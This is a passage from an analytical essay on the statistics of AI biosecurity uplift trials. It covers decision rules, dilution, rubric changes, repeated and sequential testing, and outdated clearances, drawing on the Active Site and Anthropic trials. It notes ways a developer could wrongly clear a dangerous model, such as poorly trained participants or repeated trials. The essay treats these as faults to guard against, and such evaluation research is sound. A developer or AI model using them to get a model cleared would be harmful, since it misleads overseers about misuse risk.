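The cost of a false alarm should also fall over time. Righetti thinks recent filters for weapons-related questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. He argues that companies should deploy safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them, partly because experience helps reduce their cost and their false positives. Once a company has paid to develop its first safeguards, applying them to the next model costs much less. A company that declared a crossing for one model should therefore need less evidence to declare one for its successor.

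Righetti also notes that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model other people have downloaded. A miss does more harm with a downloadable model because it is permanent. A false alarm may do more harm too, since the only effective safeguard might be to keep the model's weights private. A developer should therefore estimate the ratio of the two harms separately for each kind of release.

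### The value of another trial

A developer can also use costs to decide whether to collect more data. In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) consider a policymaker who, after a first study, can adopt a policy, reject it, or postpone the decision and pay for a second study. They calculate the highest price at which the second study would still be worthwhile and call it the abstention value, or A-value.

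Among equally precise studies, the A-value is higher when the p-value is higher, because the first study settled less. It is also higher when estimates are less precise but the p-value is the same, because larger mistakes are still possible. Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied it to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout for each. The median A-value was only about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000, and if another study cost $500,000, it would be justified for just three programmes. Most of the benefit from further research would therefore come from a few uncertain cases with a lot at stake.

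Uplift trials probably belong in that group. Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. If a miss costs $4 billion a year and the probability of dangerous uplift is 2%, clearing the models has an expected cost of $80 million a year. Another trial at the same price would pay for itself if it reduced that expected cost by about 2.4%. This calculation is much simpler than an A-value, which uses the worst case and needs no prior, but it suggests that price is rarely a good reason not to run another trial after an uninformative one.

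The time a second study takes is a stronger reason. Epanomeritakis and Viviano leave out what people lose while waiting for it. They consider this reasonable when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy, but AI models are often superseded before a trial ends. Righetti counts four frontier models launched during the Active Site trial, which occupied four people for more than a year.

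Testing several models together is part of the solution. Righetti says adding another model is straightforward once a trial has its participants, because most of the costs are fixed. He proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, separately from release schedules, and using them to check the faster automated tests that companies can run on every model.

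## Errors outside the confidence interval and repeated testing

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation between groups of novices, but not for errors that every repetition of a trial would share. If participants never learn to use the model, or graders reward the wrong things, a larger trial only gives a narrower interval around the wrong value. The decision rules described so far account only for chance variation, although a developer using the expected-cost rule can include other sources of uncertainty in the calculation.

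Errors that lower measured uplift make a declaration less likely under every rule and so cause misses, while errors that raise it cause false alarms. Random noise, such as from inconsistent graders, has the same effect as a smaller sample. It causes more misses under the significance test and more declarations under the upper-bound rule.

### Novices who get little from the model

Suppose a model quadruples the success rate of anyone who uses it properly, but half the model group hardly use it and succeed no more often than the control group. On average, the trial will measure an uplift of 2.5×. In general, if a share *d* of the model group gets no benefit and the model multiplies everyone else's success rate by *R*, measured uplift averages

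1 + (1 − *d*)(*R* − 1).

Statisticians call this dilution. If attackers would work harder at using the model than paid volunteers do, the 4× figure is the relevant one for safeguards.

The table shows how often a developer would miss this model with a threshold of 2.8× and one-sided tests at the 5% level. The standard errors of 0.65 and 0.2 on the log scale are those of the weak and precise trials in the earlier comparison of rules. A standard error of 0.05 would require about 2,400 people per group if a quarter of novices succeeded unaided.

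| Standard error | Significance test | Point estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 59% | 57% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 71% | 14% |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | 99% | 73% |

Under the upper-bound rule, a developer could therefore clear a dangerous model by running a large trial and teaching the participants badly. The significance test does well in the larger trials only because 2.5× is still far from 1×.

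If dropouts count as failures and the same share of each group leaves, both success rates fall in proportion, so the ratio stays the same but the interval widens. In the Active Site trial, 13 people with the models and 12 without them left early or missed too many sessions. The cell culture ratio was 1.25× with these people included and 1.28× without them, so dropout barely lowered the measured uplift on that task.

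It is harder to tell whether poor use of the models hid a benefit. Hong and colleagues gave every participant four hours of training in using AI, and the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. But individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). If light users had diluted the result, heavier users should have done better, and Hong and colleagues found no significant sign of this in cell culture. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, but the 95% interval, from 0.71 to 2.73, is too wide to show whether heavier use helped. People who were stuck may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

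Written tests suggest that novices fail to use much of what a model can offer. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with models scored 28% on a virology troubleshooting test in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The use of newer models explains only part of that gap, since the best model in the trial also usually beat the novices.

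### Showing that the trial could have found an effect

Drug companies have the same problem when they try to show that a new drug works as well as an old one. Effective antidepressants sometimes fail to beat a placebo in a trial, perhaps because many of the patients would have recovered anyway. If two drugs give similar results in such a trial, that may mean only that the trial could not distinguish a drug that works from one that doesn't. Regulators call the ability to make this distinction assay sensitivity. A company can demonstrate it by adding a placebo group to the trial. If the old drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect.

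The internet-only group in an uplift trial serves as the placebo group, but the trial usually has no equivalent of the old drug. A developer could add a third group of novices who have the internet and can consult a human expert. If 25% of novices succeed unaided and 75% succeed with the expert, about 19 people per group would give a 95% chance of a significant difference. If the expert makes no difference, a small measured uplift is weak evidence about the model, and the developer should treat the result as undecided and apply the safeguards.

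The expert's help should produce an effect about as large as the minimum effect of concern. If the help is much stronger, a trial could pass the check and still miss an effect of that minimum size. Passing also wouldn't show that novices used the model well, because asking a person for help is easier than getting the right answer from a chatbot. To test how well they used it, the developer could have a skilled AI user question the model while a novice does the laboratory work. If these pairs do much better than novices working alone with the model, the pairs' uplift is probably closer to what a determined attacker would get.

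Active Site's trial had no group with expert help. Participants with the models progressed faster in cell culture, which suggests that the trial could detect help with that task. But in molecular cloning, slightly fewer people succeeded with the models than without them, and the counts alone could not show whether the difficulty was the participants' manual technique or the advice they received.

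### Wrong advice in the Active Site transcripts

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It focuses on a part of the cloning task that involved no laboratory work, in which participants had to choose the right DNA pieces from a list of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. The reanalysts expected that a model given enough context would get this right.

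Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials for the task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 did.

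The success rate for the hands-on work could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the original coding. Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% an upper limit because people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Still, the possibility of a higher rate weakens the argument that novices failed mainly for lack of practical skill.

If a model gives bad advice in response to a sensible question, the low uplift correctly reflects the model's limits. But if the advice is bad only because the question was poor, an attacker who asks better questions will get more help than the trial measured. Both probably happened. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled low-quality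 prompts much worse than 2026 models do. They write that the newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that future trials could find greater uplift.

A rough calculation shows how much these mistakes might have mattered. If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 32% of the model group would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of the internet group. That is an uplift of about 1.75× instead of the measured 0.85×. The core sequence also required virus production, which people could attempt only after succeeding at cell culture. Measured uplift on virus production was 1.54×. If success at cloning and at virus production were independent, the combined uplift would be about 2.7×, just below Anthropic's 2.8×. The inputs are noisy and the 41% is optimistic, so this is not an estimate of what 2026 models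 can do, but a developer should not use the 2025 result to clear them.

### A change of rubric

Deloitte's updated rubric lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured uplift from about 2.1× to 1.53×. If the ± figures are standard deviations, this change is about 1.7 standard errors with nine people per group. The change in grading therefore moved the result about as much as chance plausibly could, and no confidence interval accounted for uncertainty from grading.

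The rubric change would also have reversed the verdict under the upper-bound rule. If the relative spread of scores stayed the same, the upper bound of the two-sided 95% interval for the outside participants falls from about 3.0× to about 2.2×. Anthropic kept its limit at 2.8×. If the new rubric reduced every model's ratio by the same proportion, keeping that limit was equivalent to raising it to about 3.8× under the old rubric. Claude Opus 4's 2.53× would then have been about 3.5× under the old rubric, assuming that Deloitte graded the Opus 4 plans with the new one. The old rubric was not necessarily better, but a developer that changes its rubric should grade the same plans both ways and restate its threshold accordingly.

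Rubric errors can raise or lower the measured uplift, so no standard correction exists. A developer can measure part of this error by having two independent panels grade the same plans, each with its own rubric, and comparing the uplift ratios. If the ratios typically differ by 20%, the upper bound should allow for at least that much error.

Laboratory pass marks can also change. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because the materials they supplied had limited what participants could produce. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen a mark to favour either one. Under the original mark, fewer people in both groups would probably have passed. With fewer successes, a significant difference would have been less likely and the upper bound higher.

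### Written tests, plans and laboratory work

Even a well-run trial with a sound rubric measures performance on a substitute for the real task. For example, Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that a model's ability to find errors inserted into a published laboratory protocol is not direct evidence that it can help a person work out why an experiment failed. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, devotes most of a literature review to the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

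Epoch AI argues that a low score on an automated biology test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. Such tests could therefore help to rule out uplift but not to confirm it. They have become less useful as models have improved, because models already scored close to the maximum on most of the tests that Epoch AI examined in 2025.

Laboratory trials come closer to the real task, but according to Epoch AI, they may overstate uplift if the exercise is too simple or if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. They may understate it if they are much shorter than a real attempt or if the participants are less determined than an attacker. Participants in Active Site's trial worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, but they had only eight weeks of half-day sessions and could not study outside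 them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) estimates that beginners need days with supervision, or weeks without it, to learn manual techniques such as pipetting, weeks to months to learn to run a whole protocol in order and on time, and years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. Eight weeks may therefore have been too short for many participants to finish. Active Site also partly blames the compressed timeframe for the low success rates in both groups. The effect of a longer trial on uplift is unclear. The model group got further on most steps and might have completed more tasks with extra time, but the internet group might also have caught up.

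A developer could try to cover this gap by tightening its limit. If it thinks the trial may understate real uplift by a factor of 1.5, it can divide 2.8× by 1.5 and require the upper bound to be below 1.87×. The next table shows how many participants this would require if a quarter of novices succeed unaided, the developer uses a one-sided 95% bound, and it wants an 80% chance of clearing a model with no effect.

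| Possible understatement | Limit for the upper bound | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8× | 35 |
| 1.25 times | 2.24× | 57 |
| 1.5 times | 1.87× | 95 |
| 2 times | 1.4× | 330 |
| 2.8 times | 1× | no number is enough |

A wider margin can cover a modest gap, but a factor of 2 already makes the trial very expensive. With a factor of 2.8, no trial could reliably show that even a useless model is below the threshold. The developer would do better to apply the safeguards or find a more realistic task.

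A developer can also treat the gap as extra uncertainty. Suppose it thinks the ratio from written plans could be wrong by a factor of up to 1.8 in either direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.3 on the log scale. If the ± figures are standard deviations, combining this with the sampling error raises Claude Sonnet 4's one-sided bound from 2.3× to about 3.1×, so the model would no longer be cleared at 2.8×. A developer using the expected-cost rule can add the same uncertainty when it calculates the probability of dangerous uplift.

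Nobody has measured how large the factor should be. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial with only a doubling of outbreak risk. These figures can't be used to convert laboratory uplift into uplift for novice attackers, because the forecasts covered accidents as well as attacks, and many people who could cause an outbreak are not novices. Until someone has compared results on plans, laboratory exercises and a complete harmless project, the factor is a judgment, and a developer should publish it before the trial.

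### Testing many models

If developers test ten models that provide no uplift, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The upper-bound rule has the same problem in reverse. If ten models all have a true uplift exactly at the threshold and developers use a one-sided 95% bound for each, there is a 40% chance that they will clear at least one. (Both figures assume independent trials.)

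Wrongly clearing a model is more serious than raising a false alarm. A false alarm affects the users of one model, but an attacker can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. If one of ten capable models is wrongly cleared and available without safeguards, correctly declaring the other nine does much less to prevent misuse.

To keep the overall chance of a wrong clearance at 5%, developers could test each of the ten models at 0.5%. The multiplier on the standard error would rise from 1.645 to 2.58. With a limit of 2.8× and an unaided success rate of 25%, developers would then need about 66 people per group, up from 35, to have an 80% chance of clearing a model with no effect.

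This may be too strict, because 40% is the worst case. A precise trial would almost never clear a model with a true uplift of 4×, so testing ten such models would add little risk. It is also unclear which tests should be counted together. A company will object if its competitors' trials raise the standard of proof for its model. A regulator could avoid that dispute by estimating how many models developers will test in a year and setting one miss rate for all of them.

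Repeated tests of the same model need more scrutiny because a developer can stop testing once it gets the result it wants. A model exactly at the threshold has a 23% chance of being cleared at least once in five independent trials. If developers had to register every trial and combine the results, they could not rely on a lucky fifth trial and ignore the first four.

### Early looks and several outcomes

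A developer can also get several chances to clear a model within one trial by recruiting in batches and checking the results after each. Suppose it clears the model if the one-sided 95% upper bound is below the threshold at any check. For a model exactly at the threshold, the chance of being cleared is 5% with a single check at the end, about 8% with a second check halfway through, and about 13% with five equally spaced checks.

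Sequential designs prevent this by requiring stronger evidence at early checks. In a common version, the O'Brien-Fleming design, a developer might check once at the halfway point and again at the end. The developer can clear the model at the halfway point only if measured uplift is at least 2.37 standard errors below the threshold, and at the end only if it is at least 1.68 standard errors below. The overall chance of clearing a model whose true uplift is at the threshold stays at 5%.

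For a trial with a final standard error of 0.2, this means the developer clears the model halfway through if measured uplift is below about 1.4×, or at the end if it is below about 2.0×. The final cutoff is almost the same as in a trial without an early check. The developer can also stop at any time and declare a crossing, which cannot cause a miss. Stopping early would be sensible if the early results looked alarming and participants were still learning skills they could misuse.

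The expected-cost rule needs no correction for early checks if the developer has a sound prior and includes all the data, because the probability of dangerous uplift depends on the results and not on how often the developer looked at them. If the developer picked the prior for convenience, though, each extra look is another opportunity to clear the model.

The correction needed for a trial with several outcomes depends on the decision rule. Under the significance rule, a developer can limit false alarms with the Bonferroni correction, as OpenAI did, but the correction also makes misses more likely.

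Under the upper-bound rule, error rates depend on whether a model must pass on every outcome or only one. If one is enough, a model with true uplift at the threshold on five independent outcomes has a 23% chance of being wrongly cleared. If the model must pass on all of them, the developer needs no correction for multiple testing to control misses, because a model at the threshold on any outcome has at most a 5% chance of clearance. But a harmless model with an 80% chance of passing on each of five independent outcomes would pass on all five only 33% of the time, so false alarms become common. The developer can avoid both problems by choosing one main outcome in advance, provided that it covers the kind of help they are worried about.

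### Results for models that developers have already replaced

Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to Righetti's article for METR, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Participants in the Active Site trial received GPT-5 a little over two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. The result therefore reflects a changing mixture of models, mostly older ones.

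Righetti's proposal for in-depth trials about twice a year would avoid this mismatch, and Epoch AI had suggested a similar interval in 2025. According to METR's article, skilled staff, particularly people who can run complicated operations, are a bigger obstacle than money. Righetti suggests companies could pool their contributions or government AI safety institutes could run the trials.

The proposal requires release decisions to be at least partly reversible. A few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten the safeguards. Righetti says this reasoning fails when nobody can undo the release, the stakes are too high, or the gap between trials is too long. A developer planning to publish a model's weights would therefore have to wait for a trial or find another basis for its decision.

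The gap could be longer than six months. If a model were released just after one trial began, the next trial would start six months later and take two more months to finish. Hong and colleagues published their paper about six months after their trial ended, so at that pace the public would learn the result around 14 months after the model's release. The developer would presumably learn it sooner, but the model might still have been replaced by then.

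Righetti mentions a possible alternative, a continuous trial in which organisers would keep recruiting participants and give them new models as companies released them. This would shorten the wait, but it would need a sequential design because the organisers would check results continually. It would also need new internet-only participants throughout, because if the organisers compared a new model with a control group from a year earlier, they could mistake improvements in search engines or online guides for uplift from the model.

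Until a new result arrives, a developer has to decide how much weight to give the old one. Anthropic's 2025 trials suggest that a clearance can go out of date within months. If all three figures come from the updated rubric, measured uplift was 1.53× for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, about three months later, 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. The later figures are about 11% and 65% higher than the first, although with groups this small some of the difference could be chance. Suppose a developer had cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an upper bound of 2.2×. An 11% increase would raise that bound to about 2.4×, still below the 3× limit, but a 65% increase would raise it to about 3.6×.

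A developer could therefore start from the old estimate, raise it by the improvement expected in the new model, and widen the interval to reflect uncertainty about that improvement. It should also state in advance when a clearance expires, for example when a successor scores a set amount higher on automated tests. The choice of tests matters because a developer that tracked an average dominated by easy questions could see almost no change and keep relying on a trial that no longer applied. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks.
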